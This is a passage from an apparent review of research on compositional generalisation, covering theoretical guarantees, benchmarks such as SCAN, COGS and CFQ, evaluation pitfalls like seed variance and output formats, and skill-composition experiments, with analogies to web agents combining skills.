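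The paper first proves that, under certain conditions, worked solutions contain enough information to separate the skills from the routing. One condition is that different choices must leave different visible traces. For example, the line after 2(*x* + 3) = 14 shows whether the solver divided first (*x* + 3 = 7) or expanded first (2*x* + 6 = 14). Another is that only a few choices make sense at any point.

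Even after a model has separated the pieces, a new task can combine them in a way it never saw in training. The paper's guarantee that the pieces will fit together holds only if every local join in the new task has a "witness", a compatible training example of the same pieces meeting. Suppose an agent has trained on checkboxes-then-password and password-then-dialog. The guarantee can apply to the sequence of all three, since the agent has seen both joins, but not to going directly from checkboxes to dialog, which is a new join.

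This condition is hard to meet even when training includes many pairs. In the twelve-skill example, if training includes 33 of the 66 pairs, only about 54 of the 220 triples would have witnesses for both handovers. That count assumes that each triple has one fixed order and that a trained pair counts in either order.

The bound from He and colleagues does not require training on any composite task. An atomic task that starts on a page with the checkboxes already ticked could supply the situation that a handover creates. But neither theory gives a guarantee for an agent that has practised each skill only on a separate, fresh page.

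*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* also considers how the training method affects what a model can separate. If every problem comes with one standard solution, the same skill keeps appearing with the same routing, and a model can imitate the solutions without learning that the skill and the routing are separate. RL can help if the model already tries a useful join occasionally and succeeds more often when it does, but it can't reinforce a join the model never tries. Suppose the model tries the join in 10% of attempts and succeeds in half of those, but in only a quarter of the others. The join then appears in about 18% of successful attempts, the ones that training reinforces.

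### A guarantee for training on single steps

Theoretical support for atoms-only training is strongest for models that write out their intermediate steps (chain-of-thought). Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that trains on single steps but never on a whole chain. For example, it learns to translate English into French and French into German, then has to translate English into German by way of French.

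They prove that the expected loss on the whole task is at most the sum of the expected losses on its steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Loss is the penalty for giving the right token a low probability. If the model picks a wrong token, it must have given the right one a probability of at most a half, so the loss on that token is at least log 2, or 0.693. In a step of ten tokens, that adds at least 0.0693 to the step's average loss per token. If the average loss across steps is only 0.001, at most 0.001 / 0.0693 = 1.4% of steps can contain a wrong token. A three-step chain then goes wrong at most 4.3% of the time.

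The theorem requires the examples for each step to come from the states that occur at that step when the whole task is going well, which ordinary single-skill practice does not guarantee. Each state must also contain everything the next step needs. For a web agent, such a state could be a page with the checkboxes ticked, an empty password field and the full three-part instruction. An agent trained only on separate MiniWoB tasks has not seen such a page.

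If the training states are different, the bound adds a penalty for each step. The penalty is the largest difference in expected loss between the two sets of states across all models of the kind under study. It can make the bound useless even if the trained model would perform well despite the change.

### Which combinations training needs

Other work includes some of the combinations in training. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug trained simple neural networks on tasks made from a fixed set of modules. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the networks' predictions explained 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs on combinations absent from training. It made little difference whether an instruction, a set of examples or a scrambled code specified the task, although some of these formats needed a larger network.

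More training tasks and larger networks both improved the results. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world, where the networks had to learn to act when several goals applied at once. That experiment is closer to an agent's work, though still far simpler than using a website.

They also prove that a network can handle all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

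The training tasks must include every module, and no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the rest. When the tasks broke either condition, the networks did worse on new combinations. They also had trouble when some modules appeared only rarely, but not when a few were much more common than the others.

Atoms-only training breaks the second condition because every module appears in isolation, so the data don't determine what a combination should do. For example, an agent that has only seen pages with one task has no evidence that it should do everything in an instruction rather than do the first thing and press Submit. Both rules give perfect scores in training. Eleven pairs would be enough to link twelve skills, but this would remove only one obstacle to generalisation and wouldn't ensure that the agent generalises.

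*On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) looks for conditions under which every model that fits the training data perfectly must also be right on new combinations. Its example of the problem is a model that learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. The possible pairs form a square, and the training pairs fill a diamond inside it that covers half the area. The training pairs include every value of each number, but none of the pairs in the square's corners.

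The conditions depend on how the model combines its inputs. The simplest model studied adds up a contribution from each input and then converts the total into an answer. During training, it needs to see only the full range of each input. The proof holds even if the model trains on one input at a time, so it is a guarantee for atoms-only training. It holds in that case only because the model's design fixes how the contributions combine, so the model doesn't have to learn this.

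Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compare inputs in pairs. Ahuja and Mansouri prove that a simplified transformer will generalize to new combinations and to sequences of any length if its training covers every pair of input values at every two positions. Applied loosely to the twelve skills, this result would mean training an agent on all 66 pairs before expecting it to succeed on triples.

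These guarantees assume unlimited data and a task that the model can represent exactly. The simplified transformer also leaves out softmax, the usual method of weighting inputs, and can't write down intermediate steps. The proofs work only for models of limited flexibility, because a more flexible model could answer every training input correctly and still be off by a constant on all other inputs.

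This is compatible with the finding that larger networks generalise better, because Ahuja and Mansouri show only that the bad solution exists, not that training leads to it. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour simple solutions, which would explain their results, but they leave open when training is certain to find a solution that generalises.

### The limits of substitution

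A model can also get some new combinations right by swapping parts it has seen behave alike. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies how far this can go. In its basic task, the first two inputs produce an intermediate result, which combines with a third input to produce the answer. If two different opening pairs have given the same answers with several third inputs, a model can treat the pairs as interchangeable and use a known answer for one to predict the other's answer with the same third input.

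Such a model can be reliable only on inputs it can reach from the training data through these swaps. Chang and colleagues call this set of inputs the coverage, a narrower sense of the word than in the coverage factor. They prove that the number of training examples needed to reach all the relevant combinations grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.5 − 0.5/*k*, where *n* is the number of possible input tokens and *k* is the number of shared contexts the model needs before it accepts a swap. If *k* is 2, the exponent is 2.25.

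They measured an exponent of 2.26 when they trained small language models from scratch on this task, and 2.58 on a task with three steps. Doubling the number of tokens would require about 4.8 times as much data for two steps and 6 times as much for three. The exponents stayed the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Having the model write out its intermediate results reduced the three-step exponent to 1.76, so each doubling would require about 3.4 times as much data.

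Tasks in which one input affects the answer by two routes were much harder. An agent would face something similar if it used an order number to find a purchase and then had to enter the same number in a refund form. Even if two order numbers led to identical purchase pages, the agent couldn't swap one for the other, because the form needs the right number.

On a task of this kind, the models did not generalise fully after normal training, even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. Extending training to 36,000 passes through the data raised accuracy to 96%. Having the models write out the intermediate result helped but did not remove the problem.

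Chang and colleagues used random input-output tables so that the models couldn't exploit other regularities. Real tasks have many such regularities. A form, for instance, usually works the same way wherever it appears in a sequence, and a language model may already know this. The results therefore show a limit on what substitution alone can do, and they don't establish the same limit for language models.

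### How well the assumptions fit an agent

The theories differ in what they require from training and in which of their assumptions an agent is most likely to break.

| Theory | What training must contain | Does it cover atoms-only training? | Main difficulty for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Every situation that arises in the composite task | Yes for chains, but not where the agent must choose between skills | It may do worse in a longer task than in the same situation alone |
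| Liang and colleagues | Single steps from the composite task's own states | Yes | The current page may lack something the next step needs |
| *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* | An example of every local join | No | Nobody can list all the joins on a real website |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Every module, with no group kept apart | No | Real tasks may not consist of fixed modules |
| Ahuja and Mansouri | Each input's full range, or every pair of inputs for transformers | Only if the model's design already fixes how inputs combine | Data are limited and the model is very flexible |
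| Chang and colleagues | Composite examples with enough shared contexts | No | Inputs vary in length and several actions may be right |

An agent's success also depends on the information its scaffold gives it. Suppose a confirmation code appears on one page and the agent needs it two pages later. If the scaffold has removed the code from the record of earlier steps, the agent could fail despite having learned every step perfectly.

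Many websites let an agent correct its mistakes, for example by unticking a box. The limit that He and colleagues set on composite failure still holds, but it may be too pessimistic because it treats every mistake as a possible failure. Recovery is a bigger problem for the reverse argument, because an agent that often gets the first step wrong but then fixes it could have a high composite score and a poor score on the atomic skill, if the atomic test allows no second try.

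The website can also cause failures. In the data-structure tasks, a correct insertion always produces the correct tree, but on a live site, a page may load slowly or a session may expire even after the agent has done everything right. A bound that counts only the agent's mistakes leaves out these failures.

The coverage factor is also hard to measure for a language model, because the model's original training may already have included the combination. An agent may still succeed at a combination that is missing from the developer's own data, even when a theorem doesn't guarantee it.

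Developers can still reduce the mismatch between training and use by saving the pages that arise during successful composite runs and starting single-skill exercises from them, with the full instruction in view. The agent would then practise the situations that handovers create without practising a whole composite task. For chains of skills, this would bring the coverage factor closer to its minimum, the number of steps.

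## Text benchmarks for small trained models, and the studies that checked them

Agent researchers borrowed the practice of training on parts and testing on held-out combinations from research on small neural networks and artificial languages. Researchers trained most of those networks from scratch on a benchmark's own examples, so they knew which combinations were in each network's training data. At first the networks scored close to zero on many new combinations. Later studies traced part of that failure to test design and training methods.

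### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands in simplified English. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. The whole language has 13 words and 6 actions, and a few words do most of the combining:

- "jump left" means turn left, then jump.
- "jump opposite left" means turn left twice, then jump.
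- "jump around left" means turn left and jump, four times over.
- "jump after walk twice" means walk, walk, jump.

Each network had an encoder, which read the command one word at a time and compressed it into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turned those numbers into actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of this design and trained each five times for every experiment.

The first experiment trained networks on a random 80% of the commands. The best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. Another version reached about 93% when trained on only 4% of the commands.

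The second experiment tested length generalisation. Networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions were tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. When the researchers made it produce the correct number of actions, its score rose to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explained much of the failure.

Agent tests most resemble the third experiment. During training, the network saw "jump" only as a one-word command, while it saw the other verbs both alone and in combinations such as "walk twice" and "run around left". Lake and Baroni repeated "jump" until it made up a tenth of all training presentations. They then tested the network on every longer command that contains "jump", and the best score was 1.2%.

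The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. The phrase "turn left" appeared only alone in training, but the action for turning left also occurs in the answers to other commands, since "walk left" means turn left and walk. The training answers therefore included that action in many contexts, but included the jump action only in the answer to "jump" by itself.

Adding a few longer "jump" commands to training helped. The network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right after training with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. This fits Redhardt and colleagues' condition that no module may appear only on its own. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that "jump" alone may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking.

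A developer who adds a thirteenth skill to an agent that has already practised combining twelve others faces much the same problem. An atoms-only split is even harder. However, an agent starts from a language model that can already interpret "and then", whereas the SCAN networks had to learn every word from scratch.

Networks with high scores on SCAN could also have odd gaps. One network that did well on "turn left" correctly followed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined another instruction to plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". A person who understood the rule would be unlikely to make this pattern of mistakes.

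Bastings and colleagues argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation, and they proposed a reversed version of the task. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake changed the split so that the test combined familiar words in new ways. For example, a network that had seen "jump", "around" and "right" in other commands might have to follow "jump around right". Hupkes and colleagues report in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) that the networks generalised considerably better on these splits, but that Loula and colleagues still concluded the networks had not learned the rules.

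### What CFQ, COGS and gSCAN changed

SCAN's designers chose by hand what to leave out of training, but Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) used a program to choose in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Their dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies, and the network must write a database query to answer each one. The atoms are the rules that generate the questions and queries, and the compounds are the ways those rules combine. Training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test might ask "Who produced Inception?"

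The program splits the questions into training and test sets so that each atom is about equally common in both, while the compounds differ as much as possible. To measure the difference in compounds, Keysers and colleagues add up *p*^0.1 × *q*^0.9 over all the compounds, where *p* is a compound's share of training and *q* is its share of the test, and subtract the total from 1. With these exponents, whether a compound occurs in training matters far more than how often. A compound that makes up half the test adds 0.5 to the total if it also makes up half of training, 0.40 if it makes up 5% of training, and nothing if it is absent.

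This measure explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits. Differences in length between training and test explained only 11–22%. The most common error was to leave out part of the question, such as one of two verbs joined by "and". For the twelve web skills, the same approach would put each skill in five or six of the 33 training pairs. A poor score on the other pairs would then be very unlikely to result from the agent having practised one skill less than the rest.

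In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) objected that a split of this kind need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. Their benchmark tests combinations that never occur in training but that English speakers handle easily. The network translates sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that state who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1), meaning that something is a cat and is the one smiling. The numbers give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero.

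COGS has 21 kinds of gap between its training and test sentences. In most of them, a known word takes a new role, as when "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Three kinds need a new structure, as when phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The networks scored zero or nearly zero on new structures and did better on known words in new roles. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes handling known words in new roles as learning to fill fixed templates.

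Agent tests can also mix items that fill a familiar template with items that need a new structure. Doing the password task where the agent has practised doing the checkbox task is close to the first kind. Carrying a code from one task into another for the first time is an example of the second. A single average over both kinds could hide a complete failure on items that need a new structure.

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, a version of SCAN in which each command comes with a grid of coloured shapes and the correct actions depend on the grid. For example, "the small circle" on one grid can be the same size as "the large circle" on another. One test places the target to the south-west, where no target appeared in training. Another measures how many examples of an adverb such as "cautiously"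 the network needs before it can use the word in new commands. Accuracy on this test was still below 5% after 50 examples.

gSCAN is the closest of these benchmarks to an agent's work. One large difference remains, because the network sees the grid once and writes out the whole action sequence, while a web agent sees the page again after each action and can react to what has happened.

| Benchmark | What is new in the test | Score on familiar kinds of example | Score on new combinations |
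|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | "Jump" inside longer commands | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| CFQ | Combinations of rules that are rare or absent in training | 97.4–98.5% | 14.9–18.9% |
| COGS | 21 kinds of new role or structure | 96–99% | 16–35% |
| gSCAN | Eight kinds, including new directions and longer sequences | 97.7% | 0–92.5%, depending on the kind |

These are the first published results, and some were soon superseded. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021), Qiu, Hu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose Transformer that could relate the words directly to the grid did well on most of the gSCAN tests. It outperformed models that other researchers had designed specifically for the task.

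### Practice at combining, and a comparison with people

In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested giving a network many small learning problems with similar rules, so that it would learn how to learn. They developed this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a standard network on a changing stream of compositional tasks. In an earlier version, which Ruis and colleagues describe, the meanings of the words changed at random from one episode to the next, so the network couldn't simply memorise them and had to work them out from the examples.

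The study compared people with seven models. Lake and Baroni published the responses to three tasks: learning instructions from a few examples, an open-ended task with instructions, and extra probes of the assumptions learners bring. Only MLC was both systematic and flexible. The symbolic models followed rules perfectly but were too rigid to match people, while ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic. Devitt reports in New York University's account of the study that MLC did as well as the human participants, and sometimes better, and that both did better than ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those were the models of 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

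The result shows that a standard network can learn to combine new parts if its training consists of practice at combining, but not that it can do so after learning each part separately. The failures that Goodale and Mascarenhas found when they retested the network also raise doubt about how far the ability extends. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* independently supports the general approach. After similar training, a network handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

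The human comparison is a useful precedent for agent testers because people's answers show how a capable learner interprets the same instructions and examples, which may differ from what the tester intended.

### Variation between training runs

A random seed is the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed usually makes little difference on ordinary test data, but it can change results on new combinations substantially. Kim and Linzen trained each network five times on COGS and found standard deviations of 6–8 percentage points between runs. Their Transformer averaged 35% and one of their recurrent networks 32%, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 4 points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

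Scores on these benchmarks can vary widely between runs. In one gSCAN test, three runs averaged 55% with a standard deviation of 39 points, so the best and worst runs must have been at least 68 points apart. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) changed the random seed in the official COGS code from 1 to 2 and got 2.5%, compared with the published average of 35%. The type of graphics processor also affected the score.

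A single result can be too high or too low depending on the random seed, and reporting only the best run biases it upward. The remedy is to train several times and report the spread, though the margins can still be wide. In a later study of COGS with 20 runs per experiment, one network averaged 69% on one kind of sentence, with a 95% interval from 52% to 86%.

Testers who train their own agent on atomic skills face the same problem. Because training is expensive, they may be tempted to train only one agent and run thousands of test episodes on it. The episodes measure that agent precisely, but another run of the same training might produce an agent that combines its skills much better or much worse.

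### Choosing a model on ordinary validation data

Csordás and colleagues also asked how much of the failure on these benchmarks came from routine training choices. They retrained Transformers on five datasets, including SCAN, CFQ and COGS, and varied basic settings and design options.

Early stopping mattered most on COGS. Kim and Linzen had ended each training run when the loss on validation data stopped improving. The validation sentences were of the same kinds as the training sentences, so the networks soon got nearly all of them right. But accuracy on new combinations kept rising long after that if training continued. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, this accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. Other changes, such as a different way of scaling the numbers that represent words and positions, raised it to 81%.

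Ordinary validation data could not have guided these choices. Three scaling methods all gave 100% on the validation sentences but 78%, 62% and 80% on the new combinations.

The improvements varied by dataset. On a dataset of list operations, longer training alone raised the score on longer sequences from 50% to 65%, and a different design raised it to 85%. The average on CFQ's hardest splits rose only from 19% to 20%. Poor training choices therefore explain much of the original COGS result and almost none of the CFQ result. The figure of 81% may also be slightly too high, because Csordás and colleagues chose the best scaling method by its score on the test combinations. The rise to 65% did not depend on that choice.

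Csordás and colleagues recommend choosing models by their accuracy on a separate validation set of new combinations, because loss sometimes rose even as accuracy improved. Keysers and colleagues had advised against this, arguing that tuning on the same kind of new combinations as the test leaks information about it, so the result shows only that a network can be made to generalise in that one way. Both concerns are reasonable. Csordás and colleagues suggest making the final test harder than the validation set, which would reveal a model that had merely adapted to the latter.

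An agent test has the same fault if developers stop training when success on the single skills levels off. The twelve-skill agent might reach 95% on single skills early and stay there while its ability to combine them was still improving or getting worse. In a some-combinations split, the developers could choose a version of the agent by its score on some held-out pairs and test it on triples. In an atoms-only split, choosing a version by its score on combinations gives the developers information that the design is meant to exclude. They could avoid this by fixing the length of training in advance, or by choosing the version by its score on combinations of a different set of skills.

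### Output formats that change the score

COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula symbol for symbol. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) kept the meanings of the formulas but changed the notation the network had to write. They trained small networks from scratch, 20 times for each experiment.

Wu and colleagues' smallest change was to delete symbols that carry no information. COGS writes a variable such as x_3 as three separate symbols, and only the number distinguishes it from other variables. Deleting the "x" and the underscore raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared in training only as an isolated word. They suggest that the network had learned to produce an "x" where the correct answer needed a name, because in training an "x" followed a comma 44,846 times, while the most common name,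 Emma, did so 4,279 times.

Another problem affected sentences with deeper nesting, such as "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted." These sentences are longer, so they need higher variable numbers, some of which never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which added length and higher numbers but no deeper nesting. This improved performance enough for their networks to beat the best published results. Much of the apparent failure to handle nesting was due to unfamiliar lengths and numbers.

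The hardest test in COGS, which uses phrases like "the cake on the table" as subjects, had a similar flaw. In training, such phrases came late in the sentence and so always had high numbers. Moving some of them to the front raised a Transformer's score from 0% to 19%. Adding subjects with another kind of modifier, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", raised it to as much as 83%. But this second change did more than repair the format, since it also showed the network that subjects can have modifiers. Wu and colleagues point out that the original training data gave no evidence of this, and that a learner might reasonably conclude that subjects can't have modifiers.

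Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, uses random variable numbers and accepts any answer that matches the expected one after a consistent renaming. Most of these repairs raise scores, but the random numbers lower them because the networks had been relying on the old numbers following word order. On the sentences with modified subjects, the Transformer averaged only 4.5% on ReCOGS, and a recurrent network averaged 13.4%.

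A more convenient format can also make a task easier by losing part of the meaning. Other researchers had proposed a version of COGS without variables, and models scored much better on it. Wu and colleagues showed that this version turns "A zebra needs to walk" into a formula meaning that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, without indicating that the two are the same animal.

Most agent tests check the final state of a page or file, so they avoid the problem of variable names. They can still reject harmless differences, such as when the checker accepts only one date format or one order of clicks. If such a rule lowers scores equally on single and combined tasks, the product baseline already accounts for it. A rule that applies only to combined tasks, such as a required separator between two answers, artificially widens the composition gap. Having a person review a sample of failed combinations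 would reveal many of these cases, and reviewing a sample of successes would show whether the checker is too lenient.

### Benchmarks that rank models differently

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, tested this with six models and 18 ways of splitting four datasets. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, come from hand-written rules. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, use questions written by people, and the task is to produce database queries.

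Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of models two tests rank in the same order. It is 1 if the tests agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. The average τ between different splits was 0.22, or agreement on about 9 of the 15 pairs of models. Repeating the same split with different seeds gave 0.76, or about 13 of 15. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, which Sun and colleagues counted as high agreement.

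Splits did not agree much better when they used the same definition of compositional generalisation. Agreement averaged 0.32 between splits that used the same method on different data, and 0.38 between splits that used different methods on the same data. It averaged only 0.16 between tests of length generalisation across the four datasets, even though length generalisation seems simple to define. The two human-written datasets agreed better, at 0.54, though this may partly be because both involve database queries.

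Disagreements between benchmarks can be large. Two pretrained language models, T5 and BART, scored 95.0% and 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split, but 82.9% and 78.6% on COGS. Comparing ranks on the "jump" split has a weakness, because the five models other than T5 all scored between 0.0% and 0.4%, so their order means almost nothing. Near-zero scores are unlikely to explain the general pattern of disagreement, however, since Sun and colleagues found no relation between average scores and agreement across the whole study.

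They also removed trivial differences in spacing and missing symbols before scoring. Replacing some of the words with invented ones lowered the pretrained models' scores, which suggests that familiarity with the words had been helping them. Because the benchmarks disagree, a score from one of them is weak evidence about the ability in general, though the disagreement does not mean that scores are too high or too low. Sun and colleagues call for clearer definitions of that ability, tighter control of vocabulary and more thorough checks of each dataset.

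Agent tests are likely to have the same problem, because their atoms and tasks vary even more than those of these text benchmarks. A developer choosing between two agents would learn more from two tests built on different tasks than from a larger version of one test. If the agents rank in a different order on the two tests, neither ranking reliably predicts how well they would combine skills on a third set of tasks.

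## Experiments that teach skills by example

The networks that failed on SCAN and COGS began with no knowledge of language. In later experiments, researchers start with a pretrained language model and teach it a few more skills by example. Some fine-tune the model on texts that demonstrate the skills, some put demonstrations in the prompt, and some train a small add-on block for each skill and leave the model unchanged. Because the researchers choose which skills appear together in the examples, they can measure the effect of combining them there.

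### Fine-tuning on texts with one, two or three skills

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat (13 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (7 billion), and tested both on Skill-Mix. In this test, a model writes a short passage on a given topic that uses several named language skills, such as metaphor.

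GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. Of these, 4,077 showed one skill, 6,277 showed two and 3,603 showed three. The texts with two or three skills drew only on a set of 53 literary and rhetorical skills. Another 48 skills, from categories such as logic and common sense, appeared only in texts that showed one skill. The table gives the share of passages that earned full marks when the test asked for these 48 skills.

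| Model | Training texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | One skill each | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | One to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | One skill each | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | One to three skills | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

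Training LLaMA on single skills nearly doubled its score on single skills but hardly changed its score on combining three. Adding texts that combined other skills raised the three-skill score to 37%. Both models also got better at combining four and five skills, although no training text contained more than three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills.

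The best results come from a split in which training included some combinations of skills, so they aren't evidence that a model can combine skills it has only practised separately. The rows for single-skill training give more direct evidence, and they show only small gains on three or more skills.

Each score counts the best of three attempts, so multiplying the solo scores would give the wrong baseline. If the attempts are independent and the skills equally hard, Mistral's 97% on one skill means it succeeds on about 69% of individual attempts. It should then combine two skills in at least one of three attempts 86% of the time, and three skills 70% of the time. After training on combinations, Mistral reached this baseline on pairs but scored only 49% on triples. After training on single skills, it scored well below the baseline on both. The calculation is rough, partly because the rules limit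 a passage that uses three skills to two sentences, so the skills have to share space.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the number of training texts explained the gains. LLaMA scored 30% on triples drawn from all 101 skills after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which combined three skills. It scored 17% after training on about 10,000 texts with at most two skills each.

GPT-4 also graded the passages, and its grades might favour the style of its own training examples. When Claude 3 Opus graded LLaMA's passages combining three skills, the score rose from 7% before training to 57% after, compared with 2% to 33% under GPT-4. LLaMA therefore improved under both graders, but by different amounts. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. Each skill also has a Wikipedia entry, so both models' earlier training data probably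 included all of the skills, perhaps in combination.

### Training sets with equal amounts of practice

A text that uses three skills gives more practice than a text that uses one. In their Atom-Task experiments, Liang and colleagues kept the total amount of practice equal. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to apply chains of operations to strings of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, exchanging letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. For example, removing repeats from αββγ gives αβγ, moving the first letter to the end gives βγα, and reversing that gives αγβ.

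Each of the three main training sets contained about 5,000 steps: 5,000 one-step tasks, or 1,666 three-step chains, or 833 three-step chains plus 500 five-step chains. The model learned to write down the string after every operation, along with the operations still to do. These are its average scores over three training runs:

| Training set | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
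|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step tasks | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

Atoms-only training worked fairly well on short chains, but as chains got longer, its scores fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. The implied success rate per step dropped from 97.2% on three-step chains to 84.6% on nine-step chains. After training on three-step chains, it dropped only from 99.8% to 97.5%.

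The model also needed much less data when it practiced on whole chains. After training on a tenth of the three-step set, or about 167 chains, it scored 91.9% on three-step chains and 58.7% on seven-step chains. After training on the one-step set, which contained ten times as many steps, it scored 91.8% and 36.3%.

A worked example in the prompt may have inflated the one-step result. The main scores for three-step training are identical to those that Liang and colleagues list for tests with one worked example in the prompt. If the one-step model was also given an example that showed a whole chain, it saw a combination just before the test, even though its training had none.

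Most of the improvement came from writing out the steps. Without written steps, a model trained on single steps scored only 10.9% on three-step chains. A model trained on three-step chains scored 75.9% on chains of that length but only 30.2% on five-step chains. When each result is written down, the model can treat the next operation as a new task with a visible input, as the researchers' theorem assumes.

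Another experiment resembles SCAN's "jump" test. One operation appeared only in one-step tasks, while the other four also appeared in chains. With written steps, accuracy on nine-step chains ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation. Accuracy on three-step chains was at least 94%, but those scores are less informative. If the test chains draw operations at random, only about half of the three-step chains contain the excluded operation, compared with about 87% of the nine-step chains.

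Liang and colleagues then removed the input and the list of remaining operations from the written steps. Average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. The drop supports their theorem's requirement that each state contain everything the next step needs.

### Single-skill examples in the prompt

Demonstrations in a prompt can teach a model a skill without training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how 12 openly available models use such demonstrations. They marked familiar word tasks with unfamiliar symbols, so the models had to work out each symbol's meaning from the prompt. An asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign after them meant swapping their order, so "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad". With both symbols, "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor".

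Each prompt mixed examples of the two simple tasks with up to ten examples of the composite task, in random order. Adding composite examples raised accuracy on composite questions, as expected, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

When models got the task above wrong, they often did only one of the two operations, giving the opposites without swapping them. As Liu and colleagues added examples of the first simple task, the models more often did only that task. The researchers suggest this happened because the models matched the question to one of the demonstrated tasks, and were more likely to match it to a task with more examples.

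The models seem to have relied mainly on matching symbols. When the composite examples and questions used different symbols from the simple examples, adding simple examples had little effect. The models' attention patterns were also about as similar between simple and composite questions as within either group. Attention determines which parts of the prompt a model draws on, so this is some evidence that the models were not treating the composite questions as a different kind of task.

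Showing the intermediate result in the composite examples did not reliably help, because a model could still apply a skill at the wrong step. Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewrote each simple example as a composite one, with a special symbol marking the missing step. This format showed the model where each skill belonged in the sequence.

Most of these prompts included examples of the combination in the question, so that combination was not held out. The result is about whether adding examples of the separate skills helps, and those examples often distracted these models. A web agent's prompt could have the same problem if it contained thirty demonstrations of filling in a password and two of a whole login sequence.

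### Skills stored as learned prompt blocks

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers. Researchers can create a soft prompt by adjusting such lists directly until the model behaves as desired, even if the lists don't correspond to real words. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so learning a new skill can't erase an old one, and a developer could in principle build a library of separately learned soft prompts.

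Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, proposed using each block as a new word for a skill. They taught Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding one to each. They then froze the model and trained a separate 20-token block for each of two new operations. One operation moves the last digit to the front, and the other, inverted parity, replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0.

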